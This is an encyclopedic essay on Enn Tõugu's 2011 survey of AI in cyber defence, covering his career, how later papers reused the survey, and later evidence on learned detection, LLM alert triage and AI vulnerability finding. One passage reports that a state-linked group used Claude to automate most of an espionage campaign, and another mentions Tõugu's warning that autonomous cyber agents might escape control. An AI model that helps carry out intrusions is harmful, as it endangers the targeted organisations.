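# Enn Tõugu's "Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Defense" (2011) and its claims

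## Enn Tõugu, the 2011 paper and how it has been cited

*Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Defense* (2011) is an eleven-page survey by the Estonian computer scientist Enn Tõugu (1935–2020), who presented it at a conference in Tallinn that June. Tõugu argued that only intelligent software can defend computers and networks against intelligent attacks. He reasoned that attacks move too fast and involve too much data for people to handle unless machines do much of the work. He also thought software with fixed rules was inadequate because attackers keep changing their methods, so defenders need programs that can learn and adapt.

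Tõugu wrote the paper shortly before neural nets (programs made of many simple connected units that learn to classify patterns from examples) began the rapid advance that led to today's AI systems. It therefore shows what a well-informed specialist expected at the time. He signed it "Tyugu", as he did his other papers in English, and library catalogues use both spellings.

### Career

Soviet authorities deported Tõugu's family to Russia in June 1941, when he was six, and both his parents died there before he returned in 1946 (Krayneva, Meriste and Sanborn, *Enn Tyugu*, 2022). He came to AI from engineering. After taking an engineering degree in Tallinn, he went to work at an excavator factory and in 1959 won a place on a two-year computing course in Leningrad. He then worked at a research institute in Tallinn, which built STEM, one of the first minicomputers in the region, between 1962 and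 1964. STEM was reliable enough for a Leningrad factory to keep it in an ordinary engineering department, without technicians on call around the clock.

His main scientific work was in declarative programming, in which the user states what is known and what is wanted and the machine works out the steps. Tõugu's laboratory at the Institute of Cybernetics in Tallinn developed one such system, called PRIZ. An engineer would describe a problem as a set of quantities and the relations between them. For example, given the relations between voltage, current, resistance and power, and the values of any two, such a system can write a program to compute the other two. In his history of the period, *Computing and Computer Science in the Soviet Baltic Region* (2009), Tõugu mentions applications at a generator works in Leningrad and a rocket engine plant in Dnepropetrovsk.

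In the 1980s Tõugu helped found START, a Soviet response to Japan's Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer for AI. About thirty Estonians took part and produced a workstation and a programming environment called NUT. Engineers later used NUT to simulate hydraulic systems and, closer to defence, the radar coverage of Estonia.

Tõugu taught software engineering in Stockholm from 1992 to 2000 and then returned to Tallinn. His textbook *Algorithms and Architectures of Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2007. He became scientist-advisor to the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCD COE) the same year, according to *Enn Tõugu*, a profile by Academia Europaea, which had elected him a member. He retired in 2016. Colleagues at Tallinn University of Technology remembered him as the founder of Estonian computer science, while Krayneva and colleagues describe him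 as one of its founders.

Tõugu was in his mid-seventies when he wrote the survey, and he had worked for some forty years on programs that reason from explicit descriptions written by people. Expert systems belong to the same tradition. They store expert knowledge and use a program called an inference engine to apply it to the case in hand. Tõugu's high hopes for expert systems are what one would expect from someone with his experience. That background is worth remembering when later writers repeat his claims, though it does not make them wrong.

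### The centre and the conference

In April 2007 cyber attacks hit the Estonian government, banks, media and other targets. Many were distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it stops working. The prevailing view is that the attackers were politically motivated hackers ("hacktivists") who supported the Russian government's policy. The CCD COE opened in Tallinn the following year. NATO accredits the centre, but it is outside NATO's command structure, and its sponsoring countries fund and staff it. In 2011 it had eight sponsors, including Estonia, Germany, Italy and Spain.

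Tõugu himself described the attack first and then the centre in a 2012 abstract on Academia Europaea's *Enn Tyugu* page. He also complained that research on protecting information was mainly reactive, with new defences arriving only after new threats. The wish to get ahead of attackers also recurs throughout the 2011 paper.

Gareth Niblett, who chaired an information security group at BCS, the British professional body for computing, attended the 2011 conference and found that most delegates considered the 2007 attacks a minor annoyance rather than a cyber war, though they accepted that the next attack might go further. At the same conference, the German analyst Ralph Langner presented the more recent Stuxnet, a worm made to sabotage industrial equipment, as the first cyber weapon ever deployed.

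The meeting was the third International Conference on Cyber Conflict, held on 7–10 June. The series began with a June 2009 conference on cyber warfare, whose papers were published as *The Virtual Battlefield*. The 2011 theme was "Generating Cyber Forces", meaning the people, technology and organisations that a country needs for conflict in computer networks. More than 380 experts attended. Tõugu was scheduled to speak for half an hour in the small hall at 5 p.m. on 8 June, according to the CCD COE's *3rd International Conference on Cyber Conflict Agenda available*.

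He also edited the proceedings, with Christian Czosseck and Thomas Wingfield. The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *3rd CyCon 2011*, lists thirteen papers in the volume, seven on strategy and law and six on technical matters. Tõugu's is the first of the technical papers. Editors of conference proceedings commonly contribute papers, but this one also came from within the organisation that published it.

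### The paper

*Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Defense* (2011) is a narrative survey of works that Tõugu chose by his own judgement. He did not state a method for selecting them, as a systematic review would, and he ran no experiments. The paper's library catalogue entry gives 43 references, at least seven of them to work that Tõugu wrote or co-wrote, including an expert system for choosing security measures. When he ranks one method above another, the ranking rests on one expert's reading of the literature up to about 2010. The survey is respectable evidence of what researchers were working on, but much weaker evidence of what worked best, because nobody had compared the methods on the same task.

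The paper has five parts, the last of which is a conclusion. In the introduction Tõugu argues for automation, and in the short second part he explains what AI is. The third part, the longest, covers AI methods under six headings: neural nets, expert systems, intelligent agents, search, learning and constraint solving. Under each heading he names uses in cyber defence, such as intrusion detection (watching a network or computer for signs of attack). The fourth part is about what defenders still lacked and the more distant future. In it he contrasts the "narrow AI" of the day, built for one kind of problem, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be able to handle knowledge across all fields.

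Three conclusions matter for what follows:

- Neural nets are the most widely applicable AI method in cyber defence so far.
- Expert systems are the most promising method for decision support, that is, for helping people to choose a response.
- Defenders need better AI than attackers have.

The first two conclusions are judgements about the state of the field in 2011 and could go out of date. Tõugu writes in the abstract that useful applications "already exist", above all neural nets in perimeter defence (guarding the boundary between a network and the outside world), while intelligent decision support is among the problems "yet unsolved". The third conclusion sets a requirement that would hold whenever both sides use AI.

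The 2011 survey contains little about the dangers of autonomous weapons. One short subsection covers intelligent agents, by which Tõugu meant software that acts on its own initiative, reacts to events and communicates with other agents. He presents them as a promising defence against DDoS attacks and does not discuss what would happen if the defenders lost control of them. He did give a warning a year later, at the June 2012 conference, where he said that intelligent cyber weapons might become hard to control and that software agents might start a conflict by themselves, as AFP reported in *Cyber experts warn of 'intelligent weapons'* (2012). That warning relates to his 2012 paper, *Command and Control of Cyber Weapons*. Command and control is the way a commander sets goals for forces or software, follows what they do and corrects them.

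### Citation and reuse

Searches up to December 2026 found no dated citation count for the paper in any named index. The Estonian digital archive shows 2,796 downloads of the complete proceedings, *2011 3rd International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2011), but that figure doesn't measure how many people read Tõugu's eleven pages. Three surveys, from 2017, 2019 and 2024, give examples of how the paper has been used, but they are not a representative sample of the field, which is large. The Emerging Technology Observatory, an American project that tracks research, counts 4,162 English-language articles on AI and cyber defence from India alone between 2019 and 2024, and puts that at 23% of the world total. This implies about 18,000 articles worldwide.

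Bogatinov, Bogdanoski and Angelevski (2017), in *AI-Based Cyber Defense for More Secure Cyberspace*, follow the reasoning of the 2011 abstract almost step by step. They argue that there is too much data for people to handle, that "conventional, fixed algorithms" cannot cope with evolving attacks, and that AI is the remedy. They credit Tõugu at the end of the passage and then propose their own defence model, which is an ordinary use of an older survey as a premise.

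Ensar Şeker was also at the CCD COE when he wrote *Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques / Applications in Cyber Defense* (2019), and he follows Tõugu more closely. Both abstracts include the words "it is difficult to develop software with conventional fixed algorithms" and claim that many problems of cyber defence can be solved only with AI. Şeker's abstract does not mention Tõugu, which means little by itself because abstracts seldom carry references, and the body cites the 2011 paper in three places. But his account of methods has the same six headings in the same order, and much of the text under them follows the earlier survey without citing it.

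The dates of Şeker's sources matter more than the wording. He aimed to explain AI methods "with current examples", and he does discuss newer systems elsewhere in the article, such as IBM's question-answering program Watson and a security platform from MIT. But in the six subsections on methods, the only dated source later than 2010 is Tõugu's paper. A reader in 2019 would have read there that expert systems are the most used AI tools, a judgment Tõugu made in 2011. By 2019 machine learning had overtaken them, and the newer systems Şeker describes rely on it.

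Papers can repeat an earlier paper's references as well as its verdicts. To show that genetic algorithms and fuzzy logic were useful in detecting threats, Tõugu cited a 2010 paper by Hosseini and colleagues on "computer aided detection". The phrase comes from medical imaging, where it refers to software that marks suspicious spots on scans. Şeker cites the same paper for the same point about cyber threats. It seems unlikely that anyone who cited it for this point had checked what the software was meant to detect.

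The most recent of the three surveys is also the least careful with its sources. Iskren Tairov, who teaches at an academy of economics in Svishtov, Bulgaria, published *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Confronting Cybersecurity Issues* (2024) with the University of National and World Economy in Sofia. He set out to use literature from 2018 to 2023, with exceptions for older studies critical to the conclusions, but his conclusions are largely Tõugu's from 2011. Tairov writes that neural networks supply "the most relevant AI results for cybersecurity" and that other fields still urgently need better methods. He names decision aid, contextual awareness and data management, where Tõugu had named decision support, situation awareness and knowledge management. Tõugu recommended expert systems for these fields, and Tairov writes that "the most fascinating aspect of this situation is the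 advancement of expert algorithms". Tairov does not cite Tõugu in this passage. He cites the 2011 paper only once, earlier, for a remark that fitting AI tools into existing security systems takes time and planning.

The rewording also causes problems. Where Şeker lists "zombie detection" among the uses of neural nets (a zombie is a computer that an attacker has hijacked), Tairov has "ghost verification", which is not a term in computer security. Tõugu pointed to experience with DDoS attacks when he wrote that defenders with limited resources can hold off a large attack if they use intelligent methods. Tairov's conclusion applies the claim to threats in general and leaves out the DDoS attacks, so a reader can no longer see what the evidence was. Tairov also cites Hosseini, using his 2012 paper on classifying lung images to support the statement that machine learning "can be beaten".

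All three surveys cite the 2011 paper as background. Neither Şeker nor Tairov reports a test of its claims, such as running neural nets and rival methods on the same recorded network traffic, or measuring whether analysts choose better responses with an expert system than without one. The closest thing in Tairov's article is an opinion survey by the consultancy Capgemini, in which 69% of more than 850 executives believed that AI was necessary for security. When Tõugu's ranking of methods reappears in 2019 and 2024, it is still his own reading of the literature before 2011, though a reader who sees it in all three years may think that several people reached it independently.

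## The methods the paper surveyed and what became of them

Tõugu began with neural nets, and speed was a large part of his case for them. A net takes in numbers, such as how long a network connection lasted, how much data it carried and how many logins failed. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to other units, and the last units output a label such as "normal" or "attack". In training, an algorithm compares these labels with the correct ones for known examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, so nobody has to write down what an attack looks like. A trained net needs little more than multiplication and addition, and many units can work at once, so special-purpose chips or graphics processors can run it fast enough to keep up with network traffic. Tõugu listed uses in detecting intrusions, worms and spam, and in classifying malware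 (malicious software).

Tõugu discussed learning under its own heading, since it also covers methods other than neural nets. Supervised learning needs examples that people have labelled, such as emails marked as spam or harmless, while unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data. A program might find that an accountant always logs in from the same two machines during office hours, so a login from a third machine at 3 a.m. would stand out. He thought unsupervised learning was especially useful in cyber defence because defenders can collect very large logs.

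### Expert systems, search and constraint solving

An expert system stores specialists' knowledge as rules in a knowledge base, for example that a server holding medical records needs encryption if it accepts connections from the internet. An inference engine chains these rules, so that the conclusion of one can trigger another. An engine with an empty knowledge base is called a shell, and a buyer can fill it with knowledge of any field. Filling it takes the most work, because specialists have to write down what they know and keep it up to date.

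Tõugu's own example was a system for planning security, which he built with Jyri Kivimaa and Andres Ojamaa and which they described in *Graded Security Expert System* (2009). It helps managers decide which protections to buy on a limited budget. The user rates how much confidentiality, integrity, availability and "mission criticality" a computer system needs, each on a scale from 0 to 3. Nine groups of measures, such as user training, backup, firewalls and encryption, also have levels from 0 to 3. The knowledge base holds figures from banking for what each level costs and how much confidence it gives, from 0 to 100. For each possible budget, the program looks for the combination with the highest weighted average confidence:

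S = a₁l₁ + a₂l₂ + … + a₉l₉

Here lᵢ is the confidence that measure group i provides and aᵢ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Nine groups at four levels give 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations, so checking them all for 70 possible budgets would take about 18 million evaluations. The three authors instead used dynamic programming, which builds up the answer one group at a time. Because the score is a sum, the best way to spend 20 units on the first three groups does not depend on the levels chosen for the other six, so the program can discard every other way of spending those 20 units. By their formula, this cuts the work to about 176,000 evaluations.

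The program's answers can surprise a manager. In the example, the best use of 35 units includes user training at level 2, but the best use of 36 units moves all the training money to redundancy. The example also shows a weakness in the method if a manager relies on the average alone. A budget of 34 units is enough to meet every security requirement, but between 36 and 45 units, the combinations with the highest average miss at least one.

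The system's designers estimated that a typical plan took about eight hours. They conceded that wider use depended on expert knowledge about costs and benefits, which could be collected "only gradually". Kivimaa (2013), in *A Cost Optimizing Model for IT Security*, developed the system further and tried it with data from Estonia's two biggest banks. He concluded that experts could supply the figures and that the results matched reality well enough. These findings are encouraging, but they come from one of the system's designers, who still described the system as a prototype.

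Dynamic programming is a form of search. Tõugu regarded search as a universal method that often goes unnoticed inside other software. He also recommended alpha-beta search, which programmers developed for chess. Suppose a defender must choose between options A and B, after which the attacker picks the most damaging reply. The program has examined every reply to A and found that none does more than 5 units of damage. The first reply to B that it examines does 7. Choosing B would therefore lead to at least 7 units of damage, so the defender should prefer A, and the program can skip the other replies to B.

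The savings grow quickly with the number of moves. Four moves with 30 options each give 810,000 possible sequences, and in the best case alpha-beta search has to examine only 1,799 of them. But unlike a chess player, a defender often can't see what the attacker has done and has no complete list of what the attacker could do next, so the numbers in the tree are guesses.

In constraint solving, the user states the conditions a solution must meet and a program searches for values that satisfy them all. The conditions might be that the public can reach a web server, that the web server can reach a database, and that nobody can reach the database directly from the internet. This is close to the declarative programming that Tõugu had spent his career on. He suggested constraint solving for analysing situations and supporting decisions, but noted that hard problems need a lot of search. It has since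 become established in security for a narrow set of uses. Amazon's cloud business, for example, translates customers' access rules into logical constraints and uses a solver to check whether the rules could expose data to the public.

### The base-rate problem

Learned detection had sceptics well before 2011. Their best-known objection was that attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. People who overlook how rare attacks are commit what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

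Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked out how low a detector's false-alarm rate therefore has to be. He imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate has to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in workplaces such as power stations and paper mills. He then compared his requirement with published tests, none of which covered neural nets. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour mostly had false-alarm rates at least ten times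 too high, while a few other systems came close to meeting the requirement.

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a broader case in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a year before Tõugu's survey. They noted that researchers kept proposing detectors that learn to flag unusual traffic, but few organisations used them. They argued that learning algorithms are better at recognising things that resemble earlier examples than at spotting something new, although these detectors are meant to catch new attacks. A detector that has learned only what is normal can identify unusual traffic but can't determine whether it is an attack, and ordinary traffic is full of oddities. Mistakes also do more harm than in a task like recommending books, because a company can lose its data through a missed intrusion.

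Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to apply machine learning to narrow, well-understood tasks, not to abandon it. Spam filtering fits that advice because there are plenty of examples of both spam and ordinary mail. Their objections are therefore much weaker against some of the uses on Tõugu's list than against others.

Defenders can also reply that nobody has to act on a single detector's output. If a second filter keeps 99% of the true alarms in the example and removes 99% of the false ones, about 98 true and 100 false alarms remain, so about half are real. This works only if the second filter doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, so it helps to give it different information, such as a machine's history or whether an account's owner is on holiday. People can then examine the remaining alarms. Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), where analysts decide which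 alerts to close and which to pass on for closer investigation.

Ranking the alerts helps those analysts spend their time well. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Henze, 2026) tested a method that scores alerts by risk instead of by their assigned severity level. On eight datasets, the best versions ranked a real attack above a false alarm about 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity level. However, this measure doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If there are thousands of false alarms for each real attack, many of them can still rank near the top.

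### Learned detection in practice

Neural nets have scored well in published tests. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes DeepLog, a neural net from 2017 that learns which log entry normally comes next and flags departures from the pattern. On logs from a large file-storage system, 95% of its alarms were correct and it caught 96% of the anomalies. The base rate matters here too, because anomalies make up about 3% of the cases in that dataset, far more than in Axelsson's example. DeepLog also struggles with log messages in unfamiliar formats, as Sommer and Paxson would have predicted.

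Locked Shields, a two-day exercise that the CCD COE has organised since 2010, is a harder setting. Each "blue team" defends more than 140 machines of a fictional country against a "red team" of attackers. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how AI might take over the blue team's work and published data from a rehearsal for the 2024 exercise. The data cover 31.6 hours and 20 million network flows (records of traffic between two machines), involving about 13,000 addresses, of which 372 belonged to the red team.

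During the rehearsal the organisers also ran Suricata, a widely used detector that relies on hand-written rules. It raised many false alarms, even when there was no malicious activity, so the base-rate problem affects rules as well as neural nets. Dijk and colleagues concluded that detecting the attacks would take more sophisticated technology. They may be right, but they did not report testing a learned detector on the same traffic, so the data don't yet show that one would do better. They named measurement as an obstacle, since an exercise held once a year gives few chances to test anything. Each exercise does produce a lot of material, though. The 2026 rehearsal had 16 blue teams and about 6,000 attacks, according to Dynatrace, a software company that took part.

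Working analysts have been slower than researchers to adopt machine learning for detection. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, note that earlier studies of practitioners found little use of machine learning in security operations centers. Those practitioners blamed unreliable alarms and the difficulty of testing the models well enough for high-security settings.

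Learning has worked better for sorting alerts that other software has already raised. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, which learns from analysts' past decisions and closes clearly harmless alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) cites AACT among systems that reduced analysts' workload while missing few attacks. AACT uses supervised learning on a narrow task, with thousands of past decisions as training data.

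Tõugu's claim that neural nets were the most widely applicable method has therefore held up, as long as it isn't taken to mean they replaced everything else, since hand-written rules still raise a large share of the alerts.

### Decision support after expert systems

Tõugu hoped that expert systems would provide decision support. Since about 2023, most new work in this area has used large language models (LLMs), neural nets trained on huge amounts of text. An LLM can read an alert, search the logs for related events, look up a suspicious address and draft a report without anyone having to write a rule for each case.

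The best evidence that analysts find this useful comes from a university SOC in the United States. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students worked there as analysts for about fourteen months and built an assistant around the centre's routine. Other analysts could use it during the last four months. They reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time.

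The time saving is the less reliable of the two figures. Use was voluntary and there was no control group, so the heaviest users may have been those whom the assistant suited best. The researchers also compared measured times with the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand. All such figures call for caution because, according to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), there is no standard way to measure analysts' effort, and most industry estimates measure how long an alert stays open, not how long somebody works on it.

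Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued LLMs for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They worried less about false alarms than about missed attacks, which they feared would become more common as people came to rely on the models.

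Two tests from late 2026 support that fear. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity and gave an LLM 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. The model had to search for evidence and then close each alert or pass it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising this work, and every one missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When a search found nothing, the model tended to close the alert, although it may simply have run the wrong search. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. With one method, the review corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

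*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a similar result, in which an LLM removed false alarms effectively but often closed alerts about real attacks. The evidence it received may have contributed to these errors. The model got at most 25 log events per alert, and in a few of the genuine cases none of them came from the attack.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a stricter system called AIDA. One agent plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, a third challenges the proposal, and a fourth judges it, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Within the same structure, a small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, did almost as well as the model used in the main tests. This suggests that how the work was organised mattered more than the choice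 of model.

These results may not carry over to a real SOC. All but five of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, so the test is weak evidence about stealthier attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the alerts, and Axelsson's arithmetic applies to LLMs as much as to older detectors. The published figures imply that AIDA passed on about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or a little over 1%. If only one alert in a thousand came from an attack, then at the same error rates about 8% of the alerts reaching analysts would be real.

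Tõugu was right that decision support needed better methods, but he picked the wrong one. The expert's knowledge is still necessary, but it now reaches the machine differently. In Banstola's SOC, analysts wrote their own investigation routines into the LLM's standing instructions and kept several versions for different kinds of work. This is the laborious step of filling a knowledge base, but the people with the knowledge can do it themselves in plain English.

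LLMs are less predictable than inference engines, which apply their rules the same way every time and can list the ones behind an answer. An LLM may depart from its instructions or make something up. Banstola and colleagues dealt with this by giving their assistant read-only access and having it attach screenshots of its evidence so that analysts could check its work. They concluded that accuracy alone was not enough and that ease of checking had the biggest effect on whether analysts used the assistant.

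## Whether defence needs AI, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from it

Tõugu argued that cyber defence needs AI because people and fixed rules cannot keep up with attacks. A program can attack thousands of machines in the time a person takes to read one warning, so the first response has to be automatic. No staff can read all the logs and traffic of a large network, and programmers can write fixed rules only for attacks they foresee. Tõugu concluded that defenders need software that adapts, and made the stronger claim that only intelligent software can stop intelligent cyber weapons.

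Speed and volume show only that defence needs automation. A firewall that drops traffic above a fixed rate works very fast without any intelligence. New kinds of attack are a stronger reason to use AI, but people can also adapt defences to them. Antivirus companies have long sent out new rules that their analysts write. This approach fails only when attacks change faster than people can write and distribute the rules.

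The premises give even less support to the claim about intelligent weapons. An attacker needs a way in, such as a programming error that lets an outsider run commands on a machine. Once the owner has fixed the error, no program can use it, however intelligent. Sceptics can therefore argue that many attacks will fail, whatever software the attackers have, if organisations install fixes promptly, design their systems well and cooperate with each other. Good design includes turning off unneeded features and separating networks so that an infection in one can't reach the next. These measures don't depend on recognising an attack, so they don't cause false alarms.

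### The Conficker worm

Tõugu's own example, the Conficker worm, is a good test of the sceptics' case. He cited its effects on French and British military networks as evidence of the danger. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and Conficker spread through a flaw in Windows.

Microsoft fixed the flaw that the Conficker worm exploited on 23 October 2008, 29 days before the worm appeared, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security. Microsoft considered the flaw serious enough to release the fix outside its monthly updates, and it warned that someone could build a worm to exploit it. A security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009.

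Cenciotti (2009) reported in *French Navy Rafales grounded by a computer virus* that the French navy was among those that had not installed the fix. The navy detected the infection on 21 January, 90 days after the fix came out, and then began patching, according to BetaNews' *Conficker virus grounds French fighter planes* (2009). In the meantime it went back to telephone, fax and post. Tõugu repeated the best-known part of the story, that aircraft could not take off because they couldn't download their flight plans. Claburn (2009) reported in *Windows Worm Didn't Ground French Planes, Official Claims* that a French defence ministry spokesperson denied this.

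The British case is weaker evidence about patching, because Digital Trends reported that the Ministry of Defence was still struggling to understand how the infection had got in. The Independent reported that some service staff lost access to their computers for two weeks.

Patching alone might not have protected the French navy either. Officials suspected that the worm arrived on a USB drive, and a version from late December 2008 could spread that way. The security researcher Hypponen (2009) explained that once inside a network, the worm could also try to crack passwords and use an administrator's account to reach other machines. But the remedies, stronger passwords and turning off the Windows feature that automatically starts programs from a USB drive, were as ordinary as patching.

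Tõugu was right about the speed of attacks. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, studied traffic to a large block of mostly unused internet addresses, which people have little reason to contact. The first probable Conficker scan came at 1:44 a.m. on 21 November. Between 5 and 6 p.m. that day, 114,911 machines were scanning, compared with about 2,000 an hour before the outbreak. A committee could not have organised a response in that time, but defenders had already had four weeks to install the fix.

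He also had a point about novelty, because attackers knew of the flaw before Microsoft fixed it. According to one report, another program first used the flaw to infect a computer on 20 August 2008. No fix was available for the next two months, and a system that detected unusual behaviour might have helped. But those early infections were few, and the French navy's trouble came much later.

People also did much of the work to contain the worm. Each day an infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to fetch new instructions from them. Researchers worked out how the program made the list, and volunteers from companies, universities and domain registries registered or blocked the names first. The worm's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across about 110 top-level domains, such as .com and national endings. The volunteers had less than three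 weeks to get cooperation in more than 100 countries.

Defenders blocked domain names that Conficker used, which largely kept its author from controlling the infected machines. But nearly a million machines still received the new version, and millions stayed infected because nobody cleaned them. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the official account written for ICANN, which coordinates domain names, concluded that blocking names "does not scale".

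Conficker is good evidence that defence needs automation, since nobody could compile 50,000 domain names a day by hand, but poor evidence that it needs AI. The worm followed fixed rules and changed only when its author rewrote it in response to the defenders, who kept up using mailing lists, conference calls and ordinary programs. Those methods would have been too slow against a worm that rewrote itself within minutes.

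### Better AI than the attackers

Tõugu ended the 2011 paper by claiming that defenders must have better AI than attackers, who might use each advance as soon as it became available. At the time there was little evidence about which side would gain more from AI. Now there is some evidence for each side, much of it about software flaws, which attackers want to exploit and defenders want to fix.

The most carefully designed test is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven teams reached the final. Their systems, which combined LLMs with older tools, had about 143 hours to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that the LLMs could not have seen the answers in training. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made the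 program crash or misbehave. A proof earned up to two points and a repair up to six.

Together, the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists also found 18 real, unplanted flaws. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152 on average.

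In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the finalists' code and results and found that many of the tasks were not especially hard. Under laboratory conditions, a standard fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 flaws. A general-purpose coding agent repaired 33 when the researchers gave it an input that triggered each flaw. But the finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and the researchers credited those finds largely to LLMs.

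Reliability strongly affected the ranking. The winner scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, mainly because the closest competitors stopped working partway through. Zhang and several colleagues work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but the scores come from the organisers.

The final is good evidence that machines can find and repair flaws cheaply, but it had no attackers, and nobody had to install the repairs on working computers. DARPA then paid the finalists to examine important software outside the competition, and they had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

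*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the American AI company Anthropic, describes how intruders misused its model Claude. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the group targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reported that it broke into a small number of those organisations.

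This is one company's investigation into the misuse of its own product. It doesn't show how many targets the group would have breached without AI, and the 80–90% figure measures how much of the work the model did, not how well it did it. The case does support Tõugu's warning that attackers would take up new AI quickly. It also comes close to the forecast in his 2012 Academia Europaea abstract, *Emerging Threats in Cyber Space*, that a future cyber weapon would very probably be an autonomous agent with some ability to plan. Anthropic could stop the group because it ran the model and could see what its users were doing. No company could do that if the attackers ran a model on their own computers.

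### Early access and slow repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It gave a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, rather than releasing it (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026), the programmer Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the scheme was being extended to about 150 more organisations.

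The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that Anthropic withheld the details, and that Mythos was no better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right about the last point, restricting Mythos does little to help defenders, because attackers can use other models.

Attackers can also use models other than Mythos. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 websites. The case shows that a beginner can now do work that used to take training, though it doesn't show that free models can match Mythos at finding flaws in an operating system.

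Anthropic largely agreed with Schneier about patching, writing in May that progress now depended on how fast people could check, disclose and patch the flaws that AI had found. The backlog has since become a public problem. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos had found.

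Some of the flaws affected a large part of the internet. In October, governments and companies worked through the night to update a programming language that about 70% of websites depend on, according to ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026). A month later, Java, which many banks and airlines use, also needed an update. Its owner, Oracle, released a patch the same day, according to TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026).

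A rising count is not bad news in itself, because most of these flaws existed before anyone found them. Fixing them makes software safer, provided that users install the fixes.

Installing patches in a hurry can also do harm. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler repeated a suggestion that rushed patching was breaking systems. The timing is consistent with that but doesn't prove it.

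How much defenders gain from early access depends on how quickly they patch. Suppose a software maker's AI finds a flaw on day 0, the maker publishes a fix on day 10, and a hospital installs it on day 100. If attackers find the flaw on their own on day 60, the hospital is exposed for 40 days. But a published fix can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. If their AI finds the flaw this way by day 12, the hospital is exposed for 88 days. A hospital that installs the fix on day 11 is safe from this flaw, even if the attackers have the better AI.

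Better AI is therefore most useful to defenders who can act on what it finds. A company that checks its code before release can fix flaws without asking customers to install an update. When old equipment no longer receives updates, finding another flaw in it helps the owner only if they disconnect or replace the equipment.

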